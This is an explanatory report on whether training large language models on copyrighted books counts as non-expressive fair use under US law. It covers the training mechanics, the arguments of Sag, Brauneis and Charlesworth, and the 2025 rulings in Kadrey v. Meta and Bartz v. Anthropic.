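# Whether learning patterns from text differs from absorbing its expressed values

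## Two meanings of "expression", and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train the model by fitting it to trillions of words of existing writing, much of it under copyright. US law gives authors control over copies of their expression, so developers have had to explain, in court and to government, what a model takes from that writing. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, told the US Copyright Office that the training process analyses statistical relationships between words and concepts, and that this analysis is "unrelated to any expressive purpose of the work". The related legal term is non-expressive use, which Hansen (2024), in *Why Fair Use Supports Non-Expressive Uses*, describes as copying that does not communicate a work's expression for anyone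 to read or enjoy.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, describe the effects of training differently. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different mixes of text and found that descriptions of AI systems in the text changed how the models behaved. The two accounts seem to conflict, partly because the two groups use the word "expression" for different things. It is unclear where a model would get anything like values if training collects only statistics about words, but a model that does pick up values from what people wrote would seem to have taken some of their expression.

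### Protected expression and expressed values

In ordinary English, a columnist who condemns a war has expressed a value. A copyright lawyer would call the condemnation an idea and use "expression" only for the columnist's sentences. In this report, *protected expression* means the particular wording, selection and arrangement of a work. *Expressed values* are the moral, political or personal attitudes that a text states, endorses or displays. A written attitude needs some wording, but either can be copied without the other. A student who paraphrases the column copies its condemnation of the war but not its sentences, while a dictionary editor who quotes a sentence from it to illustrate a verb copies only the wording.

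The legal line between the two comes from the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 102*. Subsection (a) protects original works of authorship fixed in a tangible form, such as a printed page or a computer file. Subsection (b) excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author gives it. According to the House committee report on the 1976 Act, copyright covers the form in which an author expressed a concept and leaves others free to use the ideas and information. The committee meant only to restate existing law. The Supreme Court had already distinguished a book from the art it explains in *Baker v. Selden* (1879).

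Subsection (b) doesn't list facts, but courts leave them unprotected too. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, gives the example of names and addresses in a telephone directory. The comment beneath it cites *Feist v. Rural* (1991) for the rule that anyone may use individual facts, but copyright generally does cover compilations of them. An author can own only the choice and ordering of the entries in a compilation, which is why "selection and arrangement" belongs in the definition of protected expression. Hansen quotes *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, in which the Supreme Court treated the split between ideas and expression as the constitutional balance between copyright and free speech. On that view, every idea and fact in a work becomes public property when the work is published.

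So anyone may take the ideas out of a book. A developer, however, cannot get at them without first copying the wording. Developers download works, clean them, store them and feed them to the model in batches, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) treats these steps as copying that calls for a defence. The main one available is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The person who copied bears the burden of proving it, and the court must consider at least four factors, which section 107 of the Copyright Act lists:

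1. The purpose and character of the use: a court asks whether the copier, for profit or not, gave the work a further purpose or a different character (lawyers call such a use "transformative") or used it for much the same end as its author.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work: copying from a novel is harder to excuse than copying from a factual report.
3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used: a court looks at how much of the whole the copier took, and whether the purpose called for that much.
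4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value: a court asks whether the use would cost the owner sales or licence fees.

Judges weigh the four factors together, without a formula. None of the factors refers to expression, so an argument that training is non-expressive has to be made under one of them. Anthropic made it mainly under the first, by calling the use transformative.

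### Five layers of one passage

A short invented passage helps to keep apart the things a model might learn from a text. Suppose it comes from a memoir:

> My father inspected bridges for the county. In 1987 he closed the one at Harlow Mill over a crack smaller than a thumbnail, and for five months everyone in the valley drove eleven miles around and cursed him. He used to say that steel warns you once. He was right to close the bridge, and he would have been right even if the crack had turned out to be harmless.

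Its *wording* is the exact sequence of words. Its *style* is the manner that the writer could carry over to another subject: the flat first-person statements, the household object used in place of a measurement, and the saying that the narrator repeats without comment. Someone could describe a hospital or a vineyard in that style without reusing any phrase from the original. In comments that the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, Adobe counted styles among the unprotected things that training draws on. The line between wording and style is blurry, though, because a style exists only through choices of words and arrangement, which copyright protects.

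The *facts* are the closure in 1987, the five months and the eleven-mile detour, all of which a local historian could repeat. If the passage came from a novel, the author would have invented these details, and someone who copied them would have a weaker case. Hansen gives the example of a quiz book made from facts about the television series *Seinfeld*. A court saw the book as a repackaging of the show for the show's own audience. The *ideas* are that metal can fail after very little warning, and that the fair way to judge a decision is by what the person knew when making it. These are general claims that also hold for other bridges and inspectors.

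The *values* are the attitudes in the passage. The narrator ranks safety above convenience and admires a man who did his duty and put up with the blame. Only the last sentence states any of this outright. The narrator conveys the rest by choosing what to tell, and never lets the cursing drivers argue their side. Section 102(b) does not list values, but its nearest terms, "idea" and "principle", seem to cover the judgement in the last sentence when it is restated in other words. An attitude that a reader infers from the selection of details is harder to classify.

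### Tokens, prediction and loss

The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It works on numbers, so the developer first cuts the text into *tokens* (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which published its models with their data and code in *K2-Horizon* (2026), uses a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest. The bridge passage would be under a hundred tokens long.

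The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. After "a crack you could have hidden under a", a well-trained model might give "coin" a high probability, "thumbnail" a lower one, and "Tuesday" almost none. To generate text, the surrounding software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

Training uses the same prediction, but with the right answer at hand, because the developer already has the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens that really came next, which training tries to make as large as possible. Engineers usually flip the sign and minimise the result, which they call the *loss*:

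loss = − Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it)

Here P is the probability under the model's current weights, and the sum runs over every token in the text. A model that gave each of 250,624 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 12.4 per token, using natural logarithms. Losses were much lower in a test cited by the U.S. Copyright Office, which used Meta's Llama 3 and Noam Chomsky's well-known nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20 per cent, which is a loss of 1.6. It gave each later word a probability of more than 90 per cent, which is a loss of at most about 0.1 per word. Nobody could guess those words from their meaning, so the training data must have included the sentence.

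The learning happens in the next step. For each weight, the computer works out the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step, and practical systems use refinements of this rule. The weights start out random, and the developer repeats the update over batch after batch of text. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates training with a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Updating on this line makes "people" slightly more probable after "There are few", and does the same for each later word in the line. Another book in the training set might contain "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", which shifts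 some probability towards "sights". Over billions of such shifts, the weights come to reflect which words tend to follow which others in different kinds of context.

After an update, the model keeps the changed weights but no separate file of the text. How much of the text those weights hold varies widely. The legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, quoted in the same report, observe that the patterns a model learns can be highly abstract, highly specific or anywhere in between, and that the most specific patterns are the training text itself.

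The loss compares predicted tokens with the actual ones. It has no separate term for facts, style, ideas or values, so anything a model learns about those four layers of the bridge passage comes from predicting the fifth, the wording.

### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

Developers carry out this procedure in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. *Pretraining* is the longest. The K2 Team pretrained its flagship model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. Some of this text was synthetic. The team's pipelines generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents another fully open family of models, for which base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

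| Models | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | 15.1 trillion tokens | about 1.9 trillion tokens | reinforcement learning in five domains, then 330 billion tokens of demonstrations |
| Ettinger and colleagues, 7 and 32 billion weights | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 100 billion tokens, then 50 to 100 billion to extend the context | example conversations, preference pairs, reinforcement learning |
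| Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | 500 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens | about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, then 270,000 preference pairs |

*Midtraining* keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), developers shift to better-chosen text with more code, mathematics and worked reasoning, lower the learning rate so that the weights settle, and lengthen the stretch of text the model can consider at once. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that the term has no standard definition, and the size of the stage varies widely. The survey's figures for DeepSeek-V3 put it at under one per cent of pretraining, compared with roughly an eighth for the largest K2-Horizon model.

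The model at the end of midtraining is called a *base model*. It continues text and has no fixed character as an assistant. If given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, usually by more than one method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations. The arithmetic is the same as before, but only the tokens of the reply count towards the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply instead of learning from an example. Something scores the reply, and the update makes high-scoring replies more probable. With human feedback, the score comes from a second model, the reward model, which developers train on people's judgements of which replies are better. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) also describes a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which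 adjusts the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a reward model. The same paper calls the example-conversation stage rather small, with about 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion in pretraining. The share is now larger for some models, and the demonstrations for the largest K2-Horizon model come to about two per cent of its pretraining text.

The training stages matter legally because the U.S. Copyright Office holds that different uses of a work during development need separate fair use analysis. A novel in the pretraining mix may therefore be judged differently from the same novel in a later fine-tuning set. Developers deliberately instill values during post-training. In the filing that calls training non-expressive, Anthropic also wrote that Claude has "explicit values", and it traced them to a constitution, a written set of principles by which an AI model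 judges which of several outputs is best. On that account, the values come from a document the company chose, and the model acquires them after it has been trained on other people's books. Tice and colleagues point out that the usual focus on post-training rests on the assumption that a pretrained model is more or less neutral, and they designed their experiments to test that assumption.

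## The argument that training is a non-expressive use

Developers word the argument differently from filing to filing, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Training extracts general facts about language and the world from a very large body of text.
2. Copyright does not protect facts of that kind.
3. In ordinary use, the finished model does not deliver the training works' protected expression to readers.
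4. Fair use allows a developer to copy whole works when the copying is only a step towards a result of this sort.

If all four premises hold, developers may copy books and articles for training without permission. Everyone in the dispute accepts that copyright does not protect facts. The premises about what training extracts and what readers receive are factual claims about models. The premise about copying whole works depends on how one reads a few court decisions, none of which involved a generative model.

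The argument is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is to decide whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of the books and news articles they trained on. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 November Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and groups outside the case.

### Two versions of the argument

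In its comments to the Copyright Office, Anthropic argued that training is non-expressive because the copying is "merely an intermediate step" that extracts unprotectable elements from the whole body of works, and because Anthropic does not re-use the copyrighted expression to communicate it to users. Anthropic presented these reasons as a single point, but either could be true without the other.

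The *content version* of the argument concerns what goes into the model. Anthropic even described the model's weights as "unprotectable facts". OpenAI and Meta made similar claims in their own comments, which Brauneis (2024) quotes at length in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*. OpenAI wrote that a model trained on many labelled pictures of cups abstracts the "factual metadata" that goes with the idea of a cup, and Meta wrote of extracting "non-expressive facts and statistics". OpenAI (2026) still uses the content version in the motion it filed in Stein's court in September, where it argues in a heading, under the second fair use factor, that it "used non-expressive aspects" of published works.

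The *communication version* concerns who reads the copied expression. It comes from Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, who introduced the idea of non-expressive use in a 2009 article on search engines and other technologies that must copy works to function. *Non-Expressive Use* describes the idea as a principle for "machines that read for us, rather than to us". If no human reads the copy, the copying does not carry the author's expression to a new audience, so it should generally not infringe.

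In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, Sag derives this argument from the way copyright works elsewhere. He points out that courts judge whether two works are too similar from the viewpoint of an ordinary observer, and that they generally decline to find infringement in unpublished drafts. Sag concludes that authors own control over how their expression reaches the public, and that fair use exists to permit copying that leaves this control intact. Some older cases fit the same pattern. The rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of "Pretty Woman" posed no risk of replacing the song. The film *Rear Window* added a great deal to the short story it was based on, but still needed a licence because it brought the story's original expression to new audiences.

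The two versions of the argument treat the bridge memoir differently. Suppose a model learns from it, and from many books like it, to use a household object in place of a measurement. That habit is part of how the author wrote, so a defender of the content version has to explain why it counts as a general fact. A defender of the communication version does not need to explain this, as long as the model does not give its users the memoir's sentences.

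Meltwater, a media monitoring company, copied news articles to produce analytics for its subscribers and also sent them excerpts. A federal court held in 2013 that the excerpts were not fair use. The court treated the analytics as a separate service and, on Sag's reading, implied that the copying behind them would have been fair use.

### What the precedents allowed

Both versions rely on the same four decisions. The oldest is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade, a games company, copied and reverse-engineered the code of three Sega games to learn how a cartridge communicates with Sega's console, then made its own games for the console. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use. Charlesworth explains in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* that copying was the only way to reach the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect, and that the judges did not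 want to give Sega a monopoly over them.

*Sega* is the best authority for the content version of the argument. Accolade copied all of Sega's code to obtain material that copyright did not protect, and its finished games contained only a brief segment of that code. Anthropic also cites a 2003 ruling that allowed copying a copyrighted database to retrieve public-domain tax records.

The content version is harder to reconcile with *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009). iParadigms ran Turnitin, a service that checks school papers for plagiarism, and it stored students' papers to compare new ones with them. The Fourth Circuit called this use "completely unrelated to expressive content". But a plagiarism checker has to compare wording, which copyright protects. The trial judge had partly acknowledged this, writing that the company made no use of the papers' expressive content beyond comparing them with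 other works. The ruling makes more sense on the communication version, since iParadigms was not offering the archived papers to anyone to read.

The other two decisions come from the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Stein. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), libraries had scanned the books in their collections, and a search returned only the page numbers where a term appeared and how many times it appeared. The court saw "little or no resemblance" between the books and the search results. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), usually known as *Google Books*, Google had scanned millions of library books. It showed users short snippets and let them chart how often a word appeared in print over the centuries.

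The content version can account for the page numbers and word counts, which are facts about books. It accounts less easily for the complete copies, including their expression, that the defendants kept to run the services. Under the communication version, those copies were harmless because the public saw almost none of their contents.

The Second Circuit also set limits on this tolerance. It wrote in *Google Books* that the project tested the boundaries of fair use, and that Google would probably have infringed if it had given users much more of the books' expression without a licence. Three years later it ruled against TVEyes, which recorded television broadcasts and let customers search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News, which brought the case, objected to the clips but did not appeal the trial court's finding that copying for search alone was fair.

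### From an index to a generator

A library search gives page numbers, so someone who wants the book still has to find it, whereas a language model trained on novels can write a story. In its reply to the developers' comments, the Copyright Alliance (2023), a group that represents copyright owners, complained that the developers end their analysis at training and ignore output that serves the same purpose as the works used in training. In an October brief to Judge Stein, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that *Google Books*, the image search cases and the reverse engineering cases are all distinguishable from AI training.

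Accolade comes closest to an AI developer because its games competed with Sega's, and Anthropic relies on this fact. But Accolade's programmers still had to invent and write their games. The Ninth Circuit noted that it had no evidence that Accolade was trying to avoid doing its own creative work. A model's ability to write dialogue, by contrast, comes from training on other people's dialogue.

Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, also argues that Accolade had no further use for Sega's code once it understood the console, while an AI developer keeps exploiting the copied expression for as long as the model runs. This distinguishes the developer from Accolade but not from Google or iParadigms, which also kept using their copies. Those two companies even kept the full text, which is not needed to run a trained model.

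Sag accepts that a model's output is unlike a list of page numbers but denies that this matters. Sag thinks the system is working as it should if the new text does not closely resemble any particular work in the training data. Copyright doesn't stop people from writing something else for the same readers, and the Supreme Court said in *Feist* that copyright encourages others to build on a work's ideas and information.

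### What training extracts

One of Sag's examples is the best support for the content version. A trained model continuing the phrase "the girl with the dark" is much more likely to produce "hair" than "watermelon". This preference comes from a great many sentences, not any single book, and reflects both grammar and what people tend to write about girls. Sag grants that the comparison with human learning is imperfect, but finds the model more like a student than a monastic scribe copying manuscripts.

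Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, agrees that models generalise but disputes that they generalise only over facts. To test OpenAI's claim about cups, Brauneis searched for captions containing "cup" in LAION-5B, a collection of web images that Stability AI used to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The results included an impressionist oil painting, an illustration called "Coffee Dragon" and a surrealist sketch of a castle in a teacup. Captions in the LAION collections name living artists, schools of painting, colours and textures. A developer who wanted only the general concept of a cup would need none of this. Brauneis argues that developers keep it because users want pictures in particular styles, and that they train language models on prose in many styles for the same reason.

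Brauneis therefore proposes a stricter test, under which a use is non-expressive only if it does not depend on the author's expressive choices. For example, an AI tool could process the bookkeeping manual from *Baker v. Selden* to build a spreadsheet that carries out Selden's method, and it would use only the unprotected system. A language model that trains on the manual also gets better at writing explanations by learning from the way Selden wrote.

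The training loss supports Brauneis here, because a paraphrase with the same facts would produce a different update to the weights. Training therefore depends on wording, even if most of what one sentence contributes is lost in averaging.

Charlesworth goes further and argues that the works themselves remain in the model in encoded form. A table listing every word of *Pride and Prejudice* in order would be information about the novel, but anyone could copy out the novel from it. This is a good answer to the suggestion that weights must be free of copyright because they are facts. But it shows that a model contains a work only where someone can recover the work from it.

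Brauneis uses a similar example, a record of every pixel in an image, as one end of a scale, with word counts for a whole library at the other. Brauneis places generative models near human learners, who retain techniques, moods and broad outlines but seldom the exact words. That seems a better description of what happens to most training text, with memorised passages as the exception.

Whether the content version survives this depends on what "non-expressive" means. Copyright lawyers use "idea" for a general theory, but also for a creative choice that is too small to protect by itself. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a film company had taken several elements from a stage play: a secret romance between a Jewish and an Irish Catholic lover, their marriage, and two quarrelling fathers who make peace. The judge classed each element as an idea and found no infringement, although the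 playwright had chosen every one. A defender of the content version could likewise class as ideas the many small choices that training takes from each author, since none is protectable alone.

Brauneis distinguishes two kinds of expression that this argument conflates. *Constitutive expression* is any single creative choice that counts towards a work's protection, and *actionable expression* is a combination of choices large enough that copying it infringes. The claim that training is non-expressive is false if it means that training makes no use of constitutive expression. It is usually true if it means that the output contains no actionable expression, but that doesn't explain why the developer may copy the works in the first place. A novelist who learns from a thousand books and reproduces none of them still has no general legal right to free copies, and Brauneis observes that authors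 usually end up paying, directly or indirectly, for the works they learn from.

### Whether anyone receives the expression

The communication version can answer the example of the novelist, because the novelist reads the books. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit refused to excuse an oil company whose researchers photocopied scientific articles to read later. Sag accepts the result because the copies were for people to read. For the same reason, Sag rejects the broader right of "fair learning" that the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey have proposed.

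Human readers have an aesthetic or pleasurable reaction to a work, which Brauneis calls *felt expression*, and computers do not. Brauneis argues that the law should give this difference no weight. Congress called the first Copyright Act, in 1790, an act "for the encouragement of learning", and people buy a bookkeeping manual for what it teaches. If copyright protects the teaching value of works as well as the pleasure they give, a developer who takes only the teaching value still takes something that belongs to the author.

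This objection partly misses Sag's position. In a 2019 article that Brauneis quotes, Sag defined non-expressive use as copying not intended to enable human "enjoyment, appreciation, or comprehension" of the expression. A student who photocopies the bookkeeping manual means to comprehend it, so Sag's principle would not excuse the student. The objection still holds as a complaint about fairness, because a company may copy for free what the student has to buy, and may then sell a product that depends on it.

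Charlesworth objects that no court has adopted Sag's principle and that the Ninth Circuit rejected it in *Sega*. The judges did write that intermediate copying may infringe whether or not the end product does, but they were answering Accolade's claim that such copying falls outside the owner's exclusive rights altogether. They rejected that claim and then held that the copying was fair use, which is enough for Sag's argument.

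Even so, *Sega* gives Sag limited support, because the judges relied on Accolade's search for functional elements. Charlesworth finds a functional purpose in the other precedents too, such as search or plagiarism detection. The defendants in all these cases also showed the public little or none of the copied expression, but the decisions don't settle whether that would have been enough without a functional purpose.

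Sag's principle has its own limit, because a model that reproduces its training text delivers protected expression to a reader. Sag conceded in 2024 that training is not a non-expressive use of any text the model has memorised. Training may not qualify at all if the model memorises extensively or if developers fine-tune it on a small number of copyrighted works. The principle is especially hard to apply to cartoon characters. Snoopy looks much the same in every picture, so an image generator learns to draw him, and copyright protects the character as well as each drawing. Anthropic told the Copyright Office that it removes duplicates from its training data and filters the model's output to make reproduction less likely.

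Sag (2026) presented the principle to Judge Stein on 29 October in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. The brief formally supports neither party and cites two 2025 California rulings for the developers. Sag now says the principle holds only "in the absence of a significant countervailing market harm".

According to the heading of Section I.B of the brief, "vague assertions" that language models "approximate" or "absorb" expressive value do not make training any less transformative. Under the next heading, transformativeness is measured by outputs under realistic conditions. This is consistent with the communication version, in which absorption alone does no harm. Google's scans contained every word of the books, and so all of their expressive value, and the Second Circuit still allowed them.

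Some critics are more "vague" than others about what a model holds. Charlesworth writes that developers copy works to "capture and channel their expressive value", which leaves this open. Brauneis names patterns that a model can associate with a particular artist, such as composition, texture and colour palette.

In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag adds that a single text's influence on a model is typically "microscopic", and that the fragments determined researchers manage to extract are mostly irrelevant to fair use. This is more favourable to developers than the 2024 concession, under which a memorised passage counted against them once anyone got the model to produce it. Sag's summary also combines both versions of the argument in one sentence, describing the purpose of training as learning statistical patterns rather than reproducing protected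 expression for a new audience. Brauneis's earlier complaint that Sag mixes different senses of "expression" seems fair here.

The U.S. Department of Justice has also sided with the developers. In a statement to Judge Stein on 1 September, which Sag discusses in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the department argued that the court should judge training separately from any infringing output. That position fits the content version of the argument better than Sag's version, which depends on outputs because they determine whether expression has reached a new audience.

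Sag's brief leaves two questions of market harm for Judge Stein to decide on the evidence, and either could go against the developers. One is whether they bypassed a real market when they took books from shadow libraries (websites that host pirated copies) instead of buying and scanning them. The other is whether a product built on extracted information replaces the particular source of that information, weakening the incentive to produce more. A chatbot that retells a newspaper's findings in new words might replace the newspaper even if it uses only facts.

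## How courts and the US Copyright Office have answered the argument

In May and June 2025, the Copyright Office and two federal judges in San Francisco each considered what training takes from books. All three accepted, or at least assumed, that a language model learns from the way authors write, which the content version of the argument denies. Both judges still ruled for the developers on training, and the Office thought training would often be transformative. In September 2026, the first appeals court to reach the question ruled against a company whose product never showed users the text it had copied, a result that fits poorly with the communication version.

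### Whether training uses expression

Several developers made the non-expressive argument to the Copyright Office. Google told it that training takes works apart to model "mathematically how language works", whereas people wrote those works to communicate. The Authors Guild replied that AI companies want published books precisely for their expression, because good books teach a model story structure and character development. The Association of American Publishers argued the opposite of the developers' claim, saying that training extracts only an author's words and their order, not facts or ideas. This claim goes too far, since a model that had learned only word order could hardly answer a factual question phrased in a new way.

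The U.S. Copyright Office called the non-expressive argument "mistaken". It wrote that language models train on examples that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long and absorb how authors select and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". Copyright protects this selection and arrangement. As evidence, the Office cited a statement by the makers of a well-known training set that books are invaluable for coherent storytelling, and Anthropic's research on how a Claude model plans rhymes in poetry.

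The Office's conclusion is narrower than its reasoning. It wrote that training "cannot be fairly characterized as 'non-expressive'" where the model generates expressive content or might reproduce copyrighted expression. A model trained on novels but used only to flag abusive posts has absorbed just as much about how novelists write as one that generates fiction, but the Office's wording leaves room to call its training non-expressive. The Office seems to have judged the argument partly by what a model absorbs and partly by what it produces, without saying which matters more.

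Courts do not have to follow the Office, which released its report on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication" version. The Trump administration had fired the Librarian of Congress the day before, and it fired the head of the Copyright Office the day after. The Office had still not issued a final version that July, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

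The Northern District of California answered the content version of the argument more directly in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, most of them known for fiction, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Meta argued under the second fair use factor that it had used the books only to reach their "functional elements", as Accolade had done with Sega's code. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed and held that Meta's use "does depend on the books' creative expression".

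Chhabria relied on Meta's own statement that its models, during training, collect statistics about word order, word frequency, grammar and syntax. He pointed out that people express their ideas through these things, so even if a model learns only statistical relationships, those relationships are "the product of creative expression".

Meta also cited *Google Books*, and Chhabria answered that Google's search database did not depend on the meaning of the books' text. If the books had been gibberish, a search for a nonsense word would have found them just as well. A language model, however, must be trained on coherent, well-written text to produce text of that kind.

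This comparison clearly separates a language model from a search index. It is less useful for showing what the model needs, because a book of gibberish also lacks facts and ideas. A better test might replace every book with an equally well-written paraphrase. A model trained on the paraphrases would probably turn out much the same, so Meta seems to have needed good writing in general more than any particular author's sentences. That helps Meta a little, since copyright protects only particular sentences. But the paraphrases would be protected expression too, and it is hard to see how Meta could get good writing without using somebody's expression.

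Similar evidence came up in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), which Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California decided two days before *Kadrey*. Alsup wrote that Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly "because of the creative expressions they contained". One exhibit described the aim as good writing that "an editor would approve of". Alsup noted that Anthropic could have paid staff writers to write examples of good prose instead, but that would have cost more.

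These statements are not quite findings of fact. Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, so Alsup had to take the authors' side wherever the evidence was open to dispute. He therefore accepted that Anthropic chose the books for their expressive qualities, and he assumed that its models had memorised them. Anthropic still won on training, which may be more useful to other developers than a finding that training is non-expressive, because they can rely on the ruling even if the authors are right about what models learn.

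### Why training could still be transformative

Using a work's expression does not rule out fair use, since parodies and hostile reviews use expression too. The first fair use factor depends on what the copier used it for. The Supreme Court treated this as a matter of degree in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over a portrait Warhol made from a photograph of the musician Prince. The more the new purpose differs from the original, the more the factor favors the copier. The Copyright Office takes the decision to mean that a court must consider the ultimate goal of the copying as well as the copying itself.

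Chhabria held that Meta's use of the plaintiffs' books was "highly transformative" because its purpose clearly differed from that of the books. People read the books for entertainment or education, he reasoned, while they use Llama to edit emails, translate text or write a skit. Several plaintiffs had testified that they used language models to find recipes or get tax advice.

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* objected that Meta had trained Llama to imitate particular writers' styles. Judge Chhabria answered that copyright does not protect style, so this evidence did not show that Meta was repackaging their books. That answer is rather quick, since style and wording are hard to separate, but it makes more sense alongside the test results. Neither side's expert got more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books out of any Llama model, even with prompts designed to draw out training text.

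Alsup described training in nearly the same words as Anthropic, as mapping "statistical relationships" between fragments of text so that the model can respond to new prompts. He called the purpose transformative, "spectacularly so". The authors argued that Anthropic meant its models to memorise the creative elements of their books as well as the unprotected ones. Alsup replied that Claude had produced grammar, composition and style distilled from thousands of works, and that a person who memorised the modern classics and wrote in a blend of their styles would not break the law.

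Alsup listed "sweeping themes" and "substantive points" among the things that readers have always taken from books without paying again. Neither judge came closer to discussing expressed values, and Alsup thought anyone was free to take these themes and points. In Brauneis's terms, both judges accepted that training draws on constitutive expression, the small creative choices that add up to a protected work. They ruled for the developers partly because no actionable expression had appeared in the models' output.

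The Copyright Office agreed that training a general model on a large and varied set of works "will often be transformative". Its example was Raymond Chandler's novel *The Big Sleep*. Copies of the novel in several languages have little in common with a model that corrects grammar and translates emails. But the Office put different models at different points on a scale:

- Training is most transformative when the developer wants the model for research, or for a closed task such as content moderation that doesn't replace the works.
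- Training on one type of work to make content for the same audience is "at best, modestly transformative". The Office's example was a model that trains on sound recordings to generate new ones. The same model would be more transformative if its purpose were to remove unwanted distortion from recordings.
- Training is hard to call transformative at all when the output closely resembles the works, as when a developer further trains an image model on a cartoon series to generate its characters.

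The Office also treated a developer's choice of training data as evidence of its purpose. A developer who only wanted pictures of the physical world could use footage from security cameras or street-view cars. Developers often choose stock photography instead, which suggested to the Office that they want images with the expressive qualities of the originals. Alsup accepted a similar point about Anthropic's choice of books, but counted it against the company only under the second factor.

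Both judges relied on the fact that the models had not given the public any significant amount of the plaintiffs' text. Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block infringing output, and the authors did not allege that any had got through. Alsup compared this with Google's limits on snippets and wrote that infringing output would have made it "a different case". To that extent, both rulings supported the communication version, although neither judge treated non-expressive use as a separate legal category.

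Alsup's fair use ruling also covered the copies he assumed were inside the models. He held that if training reasonably required those copies, they were part of the same transformative use. The Munich Regional Court took the opposite view of memorised text in *GEMA v. OpenAI* in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that lyrics a user can retrieve from a model are legally copies, and that these copies infringed copyright. German law has no general fair use doctrine. It has an exception for text and data mining, but the court held that this covers the copying needed to analyse works, not lasting copies in the model. The facts also differed, because the lyrics in the German case had reached users.

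### Market harm without copied text

Chhabria discussed expression at greatest length under the second factor, but that factor seldom decides a fair use case, and he gave it little weight. His finding that training depends on expression mattered more under the fourth factor, which concerns the market.

Chhabria considered three kinds of harm. The first is that a model might reproduce the plaintiffs' books, which Llama could not do to any meaningful extent. The second is that the authors might lose fees for licensing their books as training data. Counting this harm would be circular, because every copyright owner who loses a fair use case loses a possible licensing fee. The third, *market dilution*, occurs when a model produces huge numbers of new works that copy nobody's text but compete with the books it trained on. Chhabria thought authors would often win by arguing market dilution.

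Meta replied, citing *Sega*, that competition from works that don't infringe is legitimate. Chhabria distinguished *Sega* because Accolade's games competed with Sega's without benefiting from the creative expression in Sega's code, while a language model writes better because it trained on the expression in books. On this reasoning, a developer's use of expression can count against it even if no reader sees a copied sentence. Sag had also argued that only infringing output should count as market harm. Chhabria rejected this argument from both Meta and Sag, because a machine-written romance still replaces a human-written one when a reader buys it instead.

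Chhabria expected more harm to typical romance and spy novels than to famous authors, and worried that machine-written books might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. The effect on memoirs was unclear, because people read them for the person who wrote them. The bridge inspector's child might therefore have a weak claim, even if a model learned a lot from the memoir's prose.

Alsup had rejected the same theory two days earlier. He wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because one person with a language model can produce countless books in very little time.

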